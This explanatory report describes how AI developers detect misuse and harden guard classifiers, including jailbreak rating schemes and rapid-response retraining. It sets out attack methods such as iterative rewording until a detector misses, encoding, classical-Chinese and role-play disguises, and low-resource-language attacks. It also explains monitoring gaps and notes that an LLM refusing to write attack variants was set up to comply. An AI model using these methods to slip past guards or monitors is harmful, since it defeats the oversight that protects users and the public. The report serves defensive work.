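Some misuse doesn't show up in any single prompt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a North Korean scheme that used Claude to get jobs fraudulently. A request for help with a job application or a programming task looks the same whether it comes from a fraudster or an honest applicant. A guard model that blocked such requests would mostly hurt honest people, so the developer has to find out who is asking and what else they are doing.

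AI companies have investigators who study accounts and campaigns. Anthropic's investigators get leads from its detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources. They work out what a person or group was trying to do and, where there is enough evidence, who they are. The company bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and other safeguards, and sometimes shares those findings with governments and other companies.

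Because investigators can't read every conversation, Anthropic uses two tools to look for patterns across large numbers of them. Clio groups conversations by what people use Claude for, while hierarchical summarization uses a model to summarise conversations and then summarise the summaries. Together with classifiers, these tools helped the company find and ban an operator that ran influence campaigns for several paying clients. A network of accounts producing political posts for different clients is suspicious even when each post written with Claude is unremarkable by itself.

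Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese-speaking group targeted roughly fifty organisations. A lead AI agent divided the work among many other agents, and the group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions. A request from one of these agents to examine a server could easily pass for authorised security testing, but its connection to the other requests makes it suspicious. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to detect related activity.

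Another case shows why it is risky to assume that attackers don't adapt to a detector. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents changed the malware and tested it again until it went undetected. These agents were evading malware detectors, but someone could use the same loop to reword a jailbreak until a guard model misses it.

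Banning an account stops everything it sends, including requests that look harmless, and requires no retraining. But the attacker can open another account, and anyone else can still use the same jailbreak. Updating the classifier protects against everyone who uses the jailbreak, provided that the developer can distinguish it from legitimate use.

Public threat reports usually give far more detail about attackers than about changes to classifiers. In one exception, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared their behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods used in cyberattacks. The most dangerous users stood out less for their technical skill than for how they organised and coordinated the work. Anthropic then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and expanded its probes to cover warning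 signs found in the study.

This usefully links an investigation to a guard, but the study could include only people Anthropic had already caught, and only cases with enough detail to analyse. People who avoid detection may behave differently. Outsiders would also need error rates from before and after the update to judge how much it helped.

A Google report from February 2026 describes disabling attackers' accounts and using what the company learned to strengthen both its classifiers and the Gemini model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Each company then sees only part of the campaign, and that part may look harmless.

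### Privacy and missing traffic

All these methods depend on records of what people send, which a company that sells guard models often can't keep. According to Swanda and colleagues, Cisco's telemetry includes the guard's response, but includes the customer's prompt only if the customer allows it. Cisco also anonymises the data and keeps as little personal information as it can, where applicable. When real prompts aren't available, it tests new versions of the guard on synthetic prompts and previously captured ones.

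Without the prompts, the developer can still notice a sudden rise in the share of blocked messages, which could mean an attack or a fault in the latest update. But a successful new jailbreak appears in the records as one more allowed message. Active monitoring and Sangfor's distance score can't run on these records because both need the prompt text. A customer could run them on its own computers and send back only the results, but someone would still have to read examples to confirm an attack.

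Anonymisation hinders some of these methods more than others. A developer can group similar prompts without knowing who sent them, so it can still find a popular exploit or a new topic. Investigating a campaign requires linking conversations from the same person, and thorough anonymisation removes those links. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which runs both the model and the user accounts, can make these links more easily than an independent vendor whose guard receives prompts from, for example, a bank's chatbot.

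Developers of open-weight guard models may see no production traffic, since anyone can download such a model and run it privately. They have to rely on published research, their own tests and user reports. Users are more likely to report wrongly blocked requests than missed attacks. An employee whose work is blocked will probably complain the same day, but a missed attack may go unnoticed unless it causes visible damage.

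Even with full access to the text, a developer can still miss an attack spread over several messages if the system scores each message separately, because each one may look ordinary on its own. Sangfor's system handles only single requests or single exchanges because, as Ming and colleagues explain, these make up the vast majority of its customers' traffic. Piet and colleagues also left out longer conversations.

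Account records can be misleading too. Anthropic describes attackers who stole customers' API keys, the codes that let a company's software use Claude. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys, rotating between them so the requests blended in with the real owners' requests. In another case, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who assumes each account belongs to one user could blame the victim, and banning the account would cut off a legitimate customer. Fraudulent resellers cause a similar problem because they pass many people's requests through the same stolen accounts.

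Evidence from outside the developer's own traffic can fill some of these gaps. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines information from Gemini with Google's own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google team that investigates break-ins at other organisations. An investigation that starts from a victim's computers can uncover an attacker's methods even if the attacker used another company's model or one running on private hardware. But it may not recover the prompts, and without them a guard developer knows what the attacker achieved but has no example to test its classifier on.

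## How is a reported attack confirmed and ranked?

A new attack can reach a guard developer as a paper, a tester's report or a group of odd prompts from live traffic. The attack may no longer work, the guard may already block it, or the model's answer may only look harmful. Analysts therefore need to confirm an attack before anyone builds training data from it. They also have to decide which reports to read first. At Cisco, software scores each night's reports before an analyst opens any of them.

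### Repeating the attack

The obvious way to confirm a reported attack is to run the prompt again. One run may be enough for Cisco's guard. According to Swanda and colleagues, its components always give the same output for the same input, so Cisco can store scores and reuse them.

The main model is less predictable. Microsoft warns that a prompt that fails once may get a different result when repeated or modified, according to *Explained* (Kumari, 2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack works one time in ten, an analyst who tries it three times has a 73% chance of seeing only failures, and needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. For an attack that just meets OpenAI's 50% rule for agent hijacking, five attempts give a 97% chance.

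The analyst also needs the same model version, settings and surrounding instructions as the person who reported the attack. Working code is the most convenient way to pass these on. For its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons (2026) plans to build attack code that other people can inspect and run to regenerate the test prompts.

Once the prompt has worked, the analyst attaches its exploit to other requests to see how far it generalises. Testers disagree on how many requests must succeed before a jailbreak counts as universal. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* requires success on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. By that standard, FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's paid testers had to get answers to every question on a list, so some of FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks might not have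 met Anthropic's standard.

### Recognising duplicates

Two reports can look different but describe the same attack, such as when someone keeps the exploit but changes the payload, or translates the whole prompt. A practical test is whether the same update to the guard would stop both versions. The analyst should still run each version through the current guard before closing a report as a duplicate, because a small change in wording may let the new version through.

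If four people independently report the same jailbreak within a month, it is probably easy to find, and others may already be using it. A developer that merges duplicate reports should therefore keep their dates and the number of people who sent them.

### Is the answer really harmful?

A model may open with an eager phrase and then give only generalities or wrong instructions, or it may open with a warning and then answer in full. Software that searches for stock refusal phrases can misjudge both cases. It costs almost nothing to run, but it agrees with human reviewers less often than more expensive methods do. Human review is slow, so developers often use an LLM as the judge.

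LLM judges make their own mistakes. For example, Anthropic's automatic grader gave points just for length. A judge that only reads an answer can't verify that the instructions in it would work, so it may rate a confident but useless answer as harmful.

More specific instructions can help. Scale AI's *Fortress* is a benchmark of just over 1,000 adversarial prompts that experts wrote about weapons, terrorism and crime. Each prompt has its own scoring criteria, which a panel of LLMs applies to the model's answer. Scale AI considers this more reliable than general criteria or keyword checks. A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. However, similar LLMs are likely to misjudge the same answers.

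Writing these criteria for every reported payload is impractical. A guard developer could instead write them once for a fixed set of harmful requests and combine each newly reported exploit with those requests.

*ClearHarm*, FAR.AI's description of a dataset, argues that many questions in jailbreak benchmarks are only ambiguously harmful, since at least one frontier developer's rules would allow a model to answer them. An analyst who used such questions could confirm a jailbreak that broke no rule. If those examples were then used for training, the guard would learn to block permitted questions. FAR.AI's dataset contains only plainly harmful requests, such as those about building chemical or biological weapons. Attacks succeeded less often on these than on older benchmarks, so a high success rate on a mixed set of questions may be a poor measure of how well an attack works on the most harmful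 requests.

If the guard passes a harmful prompt but the main model refuses it, the guard has still made a mistake, although a less urgent one. A vendor that protects many companies' models should be slow to dismiss such a report, because another customer's model might answer the prompt.

### What judge errors do to the queue

As an invented example, suppose a developer receives 500 reports in a month and only 50 describe a real attack. An automatic judge accepts 90% of the real ones and wrongly accepts 10% of the rest. It rejects five real attacks and passes the other 45 to the analysts along with 45 false reports, so half the analysts' work is wasted.

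The five lost attacks are the more serious problem, since nobody is likely to notice the error. A developer can reduce the risk by using the judge to order the queue instead of rejecting reports, and by having people read a random sample from the bottom of the queue. Cisco uses human labels to check its automatic ones. If the two start to diverge, the automatic labeller may have got worse or the attacks may have changed. Swanda and colleagues don't report how often the labels diverge or how accurate they are.

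Judge errors can change how an attack is classified when its success rate is near a cut-off. For example, an attack that gets harmful answers to 70% of requests would fall below FAR.AI's bar for a universal jailbreak. If the judge recognises all of these answers but also wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 76%, and the attack counts as universal.

### Cisco's priority score

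Cisco gives each report it collects a priority score from 0 to 5:

*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) ÷ 3

Here *T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* is the priority of the affected models or applications, *S* is the credibility of the source, and *E* is the ease of implementation. The weights add up to 3, so *P* is a weighted average.

Here are two invented reports. Report A is a new arXiv paper about a prompt template that makes several popular models write ordinary malware, the kind criminals can already get elsewhere. Report B comes from a trusted tester with special access to a frontier model. With expert guidance at every step, the tester got the model to find software flaws and write malware as well as it would without safeguards.

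| | Technique (*T*) | Model (*M*) | Source (*S*) | Ease (*E*) | Priority (*P*) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Report A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.67 |
| Report B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.50 |

Report A ranks slightly ahead of Report B if *T* is the score for techniques alone. The table uses *T* this way, as do Swanda and colleagues when they explain the weights. But in their list of definitions, they describe *T* as the average for the affected models and techniques together. Under that definition, *T* is 4.5 for Report A and 4 for Report B, the totals become 3.50 and 3.83, and Report B ranks first. The definition is probably a mistake, because it would count the model twice.

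The paper calls the technique the primary factor, yet the source's credibility has the same weight. Report A gets only 2 for credibility because it comes from arXiv. If a source rated 4 had published the same attack, the total would be 4.33. The paper doesn't give the threshold for showing a report to analysts, but if they saw only reports scoring above 4, Report A would go into the archive, and a real attack could stay there until someone searched for it or a more trusted source described it.

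New techniques are at an even greater disadvantage, because any technique that isn't on Cisco's priority list gets the lowest score by default. If that score is 0, Report A falls to 2.00. The disadvantage is partly deliberate. Swanda and colleagues write that nobody can predict which attacks will appear in real use, so they favour practical attacks and take similarity to known ones into account. Analysts can correct any automatic label by hand, but they first have to notice that an archived report needs rechecking.

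The ease score combines how easy an attack is to carry out with how easy it is to defend against. It rises if an attacker needs only a template, and falls if the attack requires a lot of computing power or a specially trained attacker model. It also depends on whether a signature could catch the attack and whether data or code for making training examples already exists. Of two equally simple attacks, the one that Cisco can block sooner may therefore rank higher. That is a reasonable way to work through a queue, but it means that *P* can't serve as a measure of danger.

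The formula also has no term for whether the guard already catches the attack, which analysts check later. When a report includes a working prompt, software could run that prompt through the guard before scoring and give priority to the attacks that get through.

### The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating

Software companies have long used a standard called CVSS to rate how severe a flaw is. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that no one will ever eliminate jailbreaks completely, so organisations need a similar standard to decide which to deal with first.

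The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft of such a standard in 2026. The draft, called the Jailbreak Rating Framework, covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it can't rate one that gets a model to give advice on biological weapons or fraud. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft until then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

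The draft scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four factors. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely people are to find and use the jailbreak.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to what existing models and tools can do | Gives roughly the abilities of a model without safeguards |
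| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly knowledgeable person to steer it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The framework adds the severity and likelihood scores to reach a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new can't be rated high just because it is easy to use. Tom's Hardware doesn't report the cut-offs between ratings or exactly how the floor and ceiling work.

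A jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful. The Forum expects developers to handle these cases through their usage policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings.

The draft closely resembles the one Anthropic published in July. Anthropic's version also adds up scores for four factors to reach a level from 0 to 4, and stops at level 0 if the capability gain is zero. Staff can then raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix or one that becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

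These scores depend on checking whether a jailbreak's answers actually work. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak has a lower capability gain if it produces many answers and only some work, because the attacker needs an expert to pick out the good ones. A judge that accepts every confident answer would overstate the severity of such a jailbreak.

The two drafts seem to score discovery differently. In Anthropic's draft, an attack can score zero just because the person who reported it has kept quiet about it. In the Forum's draft, as Tom's Hardware describes it, a zero depends on the money, access or equipment an attacker would need, which is the better test.

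### Why a rating can change

Both drafts measure capability gain against what attackers can already do, a baseline that changes as models and tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. If someone used a jailbreak to find the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner detects it.

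A rating can rise as well. An exploit that gets only ordinary malware out of today's model might still work on its successor, which could write something much more dangerous. An exploit can also suddenly become easier to find if someone posts the prompt. Developers therefore need to rate open cases again when they release a new model, when a competitor's model gains the same abilities, and when a private technique becomes public.

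A falling rating is a poor reason to remove an attack from a guard's training data. The rating may have fallen only because other tools caught up, and the same exploit could still carry a more harmful payload.

### The same reports under both schemes

The Forum's draft ranks the two invented reports differently from Cisco's formula. The scores below are also invented, but they follow the draft's descriptions.

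| | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Plain total | Cisco priority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Report A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3.67 |
| Report B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3.50 |

Report A should get the lowest rating, however many people can copy it, because its capability gain is zero. Report B should rank above it despite being harder to find, because it gives an attacker nearly everything the safeguards were meant to withhold. A plain total of the scores would put Report A first here too.

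A guard team could reasonably start with Report A anyway. The template is public, it works on several models, and a signature might stop the published version while the team prepares a better defense. Report B probably needs new training data, and perhaps a change to who can use the model. A frontier developer should start that work immediately. A vendor whose clients run small customer-service models may not need to, because those models may lack the abilities that Report B's attack would unlock.

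The setting also affects how much damage a jailbreak can do. Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique alone. A jailbreak of a chatbot that can only write text is less serious than the same jailbreak of an agent with access to customer records. Cisco's formula can partly account for this because *M* covers applications as well as models.

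0DIN, the Mozilla bounty programme, ranks jailbreaks mainly by how widely they work. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula for its JEF score:

JEF = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

*V* is the share of tested vendors whose models are affected, and *M* here is the share of tested models that are affected. *R* is the share of harmful subjects to which the attack can be adapted. *F* is the average fidelity, which measures how much prohibited content the answers contain. In 0DIN's example, an attack affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has a fidelity of 80%, so it scores 6.95.

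Thal (2026) explains in *JEF Framework Expansion* that the fidelity tests cover subjects from chemical and biological threats to copyright violations. The formula has no term for how dangerous a subject is. With the same five vendors and ten models, a jailbreak that works on only one model can't score above 6.65, even if it fully unlocks the most dangerous material. That makes JEF more useful to a company whose guard protects many different models than to one deciding how dangerous a single jailbreak is.

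### Who should assign the rating?

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in a low score. When the US government and Anthropic disagreed about the reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, they had no common scale for judging it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended in June that the US government create a central process for receiving jailbreak reports, assessing their severity and deciding how to respond. It also called for monthly meetings between AI companies, the National Security Agency and CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards.

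An outside assessor would need the working prompt to repeat an attack, and access to the model without its safeguards to judge the capability gain. Developers would have to share details they now keep under non-disclosure agreements, and the assessor would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal.

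## How do a few examples become a better classifier?

When analysts confirm a new attack, they may have only a few dozen working prompts, or just one. A guard model retrained on so few examples would mostly learn their exact wording. In *Rapid Response*, published in November 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed having an LLM write hundreds of similar attacks, then adapting the defence to all of them. They noted that people had broken several new defences within hours of release, and argued that developers should learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks soon after seeing the first one, instead of looking for a defence that withstands everything.

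### Writing variants of an attack

Peng and colleagues call the first step "jailbreak proliferation". They give an LLM one working jailbreak and a different harmful request. The LLM summarises the jailbreak's strategy and then writes a new prompt that applies the same strategy to the new request. LLMs often refuse to do this, so the researchers had to set theirs up to comply.

Some variants are useless. In one case the LLM was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions, but it asked how to build a household emergency alarm. If a guard learns from many such prompts labelled as attacks, it will start blocking harmless requests.

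Peng and colleagues tested five ways of using the variants:

- Regex has an LLM write a text pattern for every known attack and variant. Software checks that the pattern matches the attack and none of a set of harmless prompts, and the LLM gets up to five tries. The system then blocks any prompt that matches a pattern. This is an automated form of the signatures that Cisco's analysts write.
- Guard Fine-tuning retrains the guard model on the attacks, their variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
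- Embedding trains a simple statistical classifier on the prompts' embeddings.
- Guard Few-shot stores the attacks and variants without retraining anything. When a prompt arrives, software finds the five most similar stored attacks and shows them to the guard as examples.
- Defense Prompt protects the main model directly. An LLM writes a short reminder for each known attack, and software adds the reminder to incoming prompts that resemble it.

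### How well one example works

The benchmark uses six kinds of attack. One has an LLM reword a request until it works, and another hides the request in a document or program for the model to complete. The others ask the model to replace refusals with warnings, fill the prompt with examples of compliance, lead up to the request over several messages, or encode it. Each attack also has an altered version that is left out of the defences' training, such as one that uses a different encoding. This imitates attackers who modify a jailbreak after it stops working.

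Peng and colleagues ran the attacks against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each protected by Meta's Llama Guard 2. Each test set used 100 harmful requests that didn't appear in the training examples. The defences received one successful example of each attack, and the LLM tried 1,000 times to write variants of it.

Guard Fine-tuning worked best. On average, it reduced the success rate of the six observed attacks by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) and that of the altered versions by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15). The first factor is less precise than it looks, because one or two more successes after the update would have changed it a lot. The test included at most 1,800 attacks (six kinds, 100 requests and three models), so even if all of them had worked before the update, no more than seven could have worked afterwards.

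Regex also did well on the observed attacks, with a more than 15-fold reduction, but it lost much more of its effectiveness on the altered versions, as one would expect from signatures.

The variants account for much of the improvement. When the researchers fine-tuned the guard on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the observed and altered versions. With the full set of variants, about 1.3% did. The researchers repeated the original examples to make both training sets the same size, so the gain came from the variety of examples rather than their number. The choice of LLM to write the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest to the strongest LLM they tried reduced the success rate by about 40%, though a stronger LLM did not always help.

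All five defences refused more harmless prompts than before, though the increase was minimal for Guard Fine-tuning. But Peng and colleagues measured this on ordinary WildChat questions, few of which look like jailbreaks. A guard could therefore learn to block every encoded message, including harmless ones, and still do well on this test.

The experiment also assumes that the developer notices a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. The altered attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep testing new wordings against the updated guard. Peng and colleagues add that responding quickly is not enough when a single answer can cause serious harm.

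### How Anthropic uses the method

Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which adopted the method for the Constitutional Classifiers that guard against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4, cites *Rapid Response*. Anthropic planned to rank new jailbreaks by severity, have an LLM write variants and retrain the classifiers, all within "days to weeks".

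Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while attacking earlier classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date and trained a classifier on variants of the first half. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This is in some ways better evidence than the original benchmark, because people wrote the attacks and the test prompts came later than the training prompts. But many of the same testers probably contributed to both halves, so the later attacks may have closely resembled the earlier ones. The later testers also weren't trying to get past the new classifier, because it didn't exist yet.

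The update also caused more false alarms, raising the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would correct most of this increase.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into production could take days. Anthropic therefore expected to fix many vulnerabilities in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. It allowed weeks or months for attacks that reveal a more fundamental weakness, such as the attacks with disguised answers that led it to build its exchange classifier.

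Anthropic's newer documents give less detail. Its February 2026 risk report still lists rapid response as a safeguard. In October, the company added to its safety roadmap that bounty hunters had tested three generations of its production biology classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. So Anthropic replaces these classifiers regularly, but this doesn't show how much of their training data is machine-written variants.

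A developer can also respond to a single report with a narrow update. After the disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. A developer can instead make the classifier stricter about everything. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution, and it set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Widening the margin requires no new examples, but it blocks more of users' requests.

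### From 30 examples to 4,000

Sangfor's SESG system automates a longer version of this process. It starts after staff have confirmed a gap in the guard, whether a customer reported it or the system found it in traffic. The staff supply at least 30 examples and a written description of the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. For gambling, for instance, a prompt is harmful if it coaches people to bet, helps them cheat or encourages them to gamble, but harmless if it discusses gambling as a social problem, even if it uses the same words.

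Three LLMs (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1) then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmful and half harmless. Ming and colleagues use several models because they want more varied samples and because a single model refuses too many of the requests. Each half is split equally between Chinese and English, except for jailbreaks in classical Chinese.

For a new jailbreak technique, an LLM first turns the examples into rewriting rules. One rule for classical Chinese changes the style of a sentence, for example, while another replaces direct terms with allusions. The system then applies a combination of rules to a plain request:

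*x* = *o*ₖ(… *o*₂(*o*₁(*s*)))

*s* is the plain request, each *o* is a rewriting rule and *x* is the new training sample. The plain requests come from Sangfor's collection of more than 100,000, which staff have labelled as harmful or harmless. Each sample keeps the label of its plain request, so nobody has to label it. The system discards a sample if the rewriting has obscured a harmful request so much that it could pass for a harmless discussion of history or literature.

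Prompts about a new harmful topic have an ordinary form, so they need a different approach. LLMs imitate the example prompts but change details, such as replacing poker with baccarat.

### Benign lookalikes

The harmless prompts in the training data determine what the guard learns from the harmful ones. If every gambling prompt in the data is harmful and the harmless prompts are about cooking or holidays, the guard can get every label right by blocking any mention of gambling. It would then block prompts from people who want help to stop gambling.

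SESG prevents this with benign lookalikes, harmless samples that resemble the attacks. For a new topic, every harmless sample is a lookalike. In one harmful sample about gas leaks, the advice is to turn on an extractor fan, which can ignite the gas. Its lookalike describes the same emergency in the same tone, but the advice is to open the windows and leave. Because the two samples share a topic and style, the guard has to learn which advice is dangerous.

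For a new technique, the harmless samples have the same unusual form as the attacks. Most are everyday requests, but 20–30% come close to a forbidden subject. One sample for the mathematical disguise is a question about preventing money laundering, written with equations.

Peng and colleagues trained their guard mainly with ordinary harmless prompts, so it had less protection against this kind of false alarm. That protection matters most for forms of prompt that honest users also need, such as role-play, which the first version of Sangfor's guard blocked far too often.

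### Checking the labels

Lookalikes are easy to mislabel because they differ from attacks only in what the person wants. A general question such as "is this harmful?" tends to produce the same answer for a betting guide and a warning against betting. SESG therefore turns the staff's description of the boundary into two sets of instructions for an LLM checker. With the first set, the checker looks for harmless samples labeled harmful, such as an academic analysis of odds. With the second, it looks for harmful samples labeled harmless, such as a betting guide written as neutral analysis.

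The system also checks each batch as a whole. A new technique should appear with all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm, so that the guard doesn't associate it with only one or two. If a check fails, the LLMs replace the faulty samples or add the missing ones rather than write a new batch.

These checks depend on the original description. If staff draw the boundary in the wrong place, the generator and the checker will both use the same wrong boundary, and the mistake will affect all 4,000 samples.

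### Choosing samples by the guard's mistakes

SESG doesn't train on the whole batch. It first has the deployed guard label every sample eight times, with some randomness in the output. A sample counts as hard if the guard gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. All other samples are easy. (The guard's answers affect only which samples the system keeps. They don't become labels, as they do in self-training.)

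The system keeps all the hard samples and some of the easy ones. For each label, harmful or harmless, the number kept is

*H* + min(*ρH*, *E*)

where *H* is the number of hard samples, *E* is the number of easy ones, and *ρ* is 0.25 for the label the guard handles worse and 0.5 for the label it handles better. This makes up for an imbalance in the hard samples. A guard that misses most gambling requests produces far more hard harmful samples than hard harmless ones. If it trained only on those, it could swing to the opposite fault and block too much.

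The paper doesn't break down the gambling batch, but its totals are enough to work it out. There were 2,080 hard samples, and SESG kept 2,740 samples altogether, so 660 were easy. If *a* is the number of hard harmful samples and *b* the number of hard harmless ones, then

*a* + *b* = 2,080

0.25*a* + 0.5*b* = 660

which gives *a* = 1,520 and *b* = 560. SESG therefore added 380 easy harmful samples and 280 easy harmless ones. Ming and colleagues also tried the reverse, with 50% for harmful samples and 25% for harmless ones. That adds 760 and 140, for a total of 2,980, which matches the paper.

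The table compares the results on 357 harmful and 399 harmless prompts. The error counts follow from the paper's percentages.

| Samples used for training | Harmful | Harmless | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts blocked | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original guard) | – | – | 205 | 71 | 52.42 |
| Whole batch | about 2,000 | about 2,000 | 11 | 8 | 97.32 |
| Hard samples only | 1,520 | 560 | 36 | 35 | 90.06 |
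| Reversed rates | 2,280 | 700 | 12 | 32 | 94.00 |
| SESG's rates | 1,900 | 840 | 4 | 6 | 98.61 |

SESG's rates led to 10 errors and the reversed rates to 44. False alarms account for most of the difference, with 6 under SESG's rates and 32 under the reversed rates. The reversed rates gave the guard more than three harmful samples for every harmless one, compared with a little over two under SESG's rates, so it learned to block too readily.

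But the ratio can't be the whole explanation. The set with only hard samples had a ratio between those two, yet the guard trained on it made the most errors of both kinds. Ming and colleagues argue that easy samples also help the guard retain what it already does well. A guard trained only on borderline cases may get worse at the obvious ones.

The reversed total is inconsistent with the other figures. If half of the 4,000 samples were harmful and 1,520 of those were hard, only 480 easy harmful samples remained, but the reversed rates call for 760. Under the system's formula, the total should have been about 2,700. Perhaps the batch contained more harmful samples than the paper implies, or the system used some samples twice. Either would make the comparison less reliable.

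Ming and colleagues also report only one result for each set, so part of the difference could be chance variation between training runs. The advantage over the whole batch is small: 10 errors compared with 19.

The role-play results support the method less strongly. SESG's rates gave an F1 of 98.44, compared with 98.46 for the whole batch and 97.26 for the reversed rates. Using only hard samples appears to lower F1 by nine points, but the printed figure of 89.37 is identical to the share of attacks caught and is probably a misprint. The error rates beside it imply an F1 of about 93.6, a drop closer to five points. The clearest benefit of SESG's rates is that they match the whole batch with about a third fewer samples for gambling and 44% fewer for role-play. Keeping fewer samples also shortens training in every later round, because Sangfor always retrains on everything it has kept.

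### Deploy, repair or start again

In each round, Sangfor trains a new guard from the same general-purpose base model, using the samples kept from every round so far. This takes more computing power than training the deployed guard on only the new samples, but it helps the guard keep detecting old threats. If a round goes badly, Sangfor can discard the result without carrying any damage into the next version.

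The system then chooses what to do from the new guard's F1 scores:

- If the score on the new threat is below 90, the LLMs generate new training data.
- If the score is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points, the new version is ready to deploy.
- In all other cases, the system tries to repair the guard with a second stage of training.

The repair stage uses reinforcement learning. The guard labels each sample eight times and earns a reward for correct answers. Training penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms and gives the most weight to the samples the guard gets wrong most often. If the repaired guard still falls short, the LLMs generate new data. After a second failed attempt at regeneration, the system refers the threat to staff.

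Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe needed repair. The repairs raised the score for classical Chinese from 92.65 to 96.65 and the score for role-play from 93.46 to 98.44. In the role-play round, the repair also improved the scores for all four earlier threats. But the score for mathematical disguises, which the guard had not yet trained on, fell from 73.19 to 68.67. The deployment rule covers only threats the guard has already learned, so it would not detect a loss like this.

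A score of 95 can also hide many false alarms. Sangfor's test set for dangerous safety advice contains 128 harmful prompts and 56 harmless ones. A guard that caught every harmful prompt but also blocked 13 of the harmless ones (23%) would still score just over 95.

### What Sangfor reports

Each row below compares the version before a threat's own training round with the version after it, and with the final version.

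| Threat | F1 before its round | F1 after its round | F1 after all six rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| Territorial misinformation | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Gambling | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical disguises | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

The scores held up well in later rounds, and performance on six general safety benchmarks either improved or fell by no more than about three points. A larger guard would not have solved the problem without the new data. Ming and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the original data, and it scored only 20.32 on territorial misinformation, slightly below the small model's 21.56.

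They also tested the final guard on three sets of attacks recreated from published research. Its F1 scores ranged from 92 to 97, but these sets contain no harmless prompts, so false alarms can't lower the scores, and the guard missed more prompts than the scores suggest. An F1 of 92.36 on the attack that uses symbolic logic means the guard missed about 14% of the prompts. It missed about 11% for the classical Chinese attack and about 6% for the role-play attack. These miss rates are still much lower than those of the original guard, which missed about 44% of the symbolic-logic attacks.

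A round without repair takes about 16 hours: 2 for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, 5 to generate samples, 3 to check and select them, and 6 to train the guard. Repair adds another 8 hours. Working by hand, Sangfor's staff needed 40 to 90 hours for each threat and could handle three or four a month.

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had to add 15 threats to its guard, and SESG handled 14 of them without further help. The exception was an attack in a language with little text available for training AI models. SESG failed on it twice and passed it to the staff. Ming and colleagues explain that the LLMs that write the training samples are weak in such languages, so the samples were poor. A system like this can teach a guard only what its LLMs can write competently, so attackers have a reason to look for languages and styles that those LLMs write poorly.

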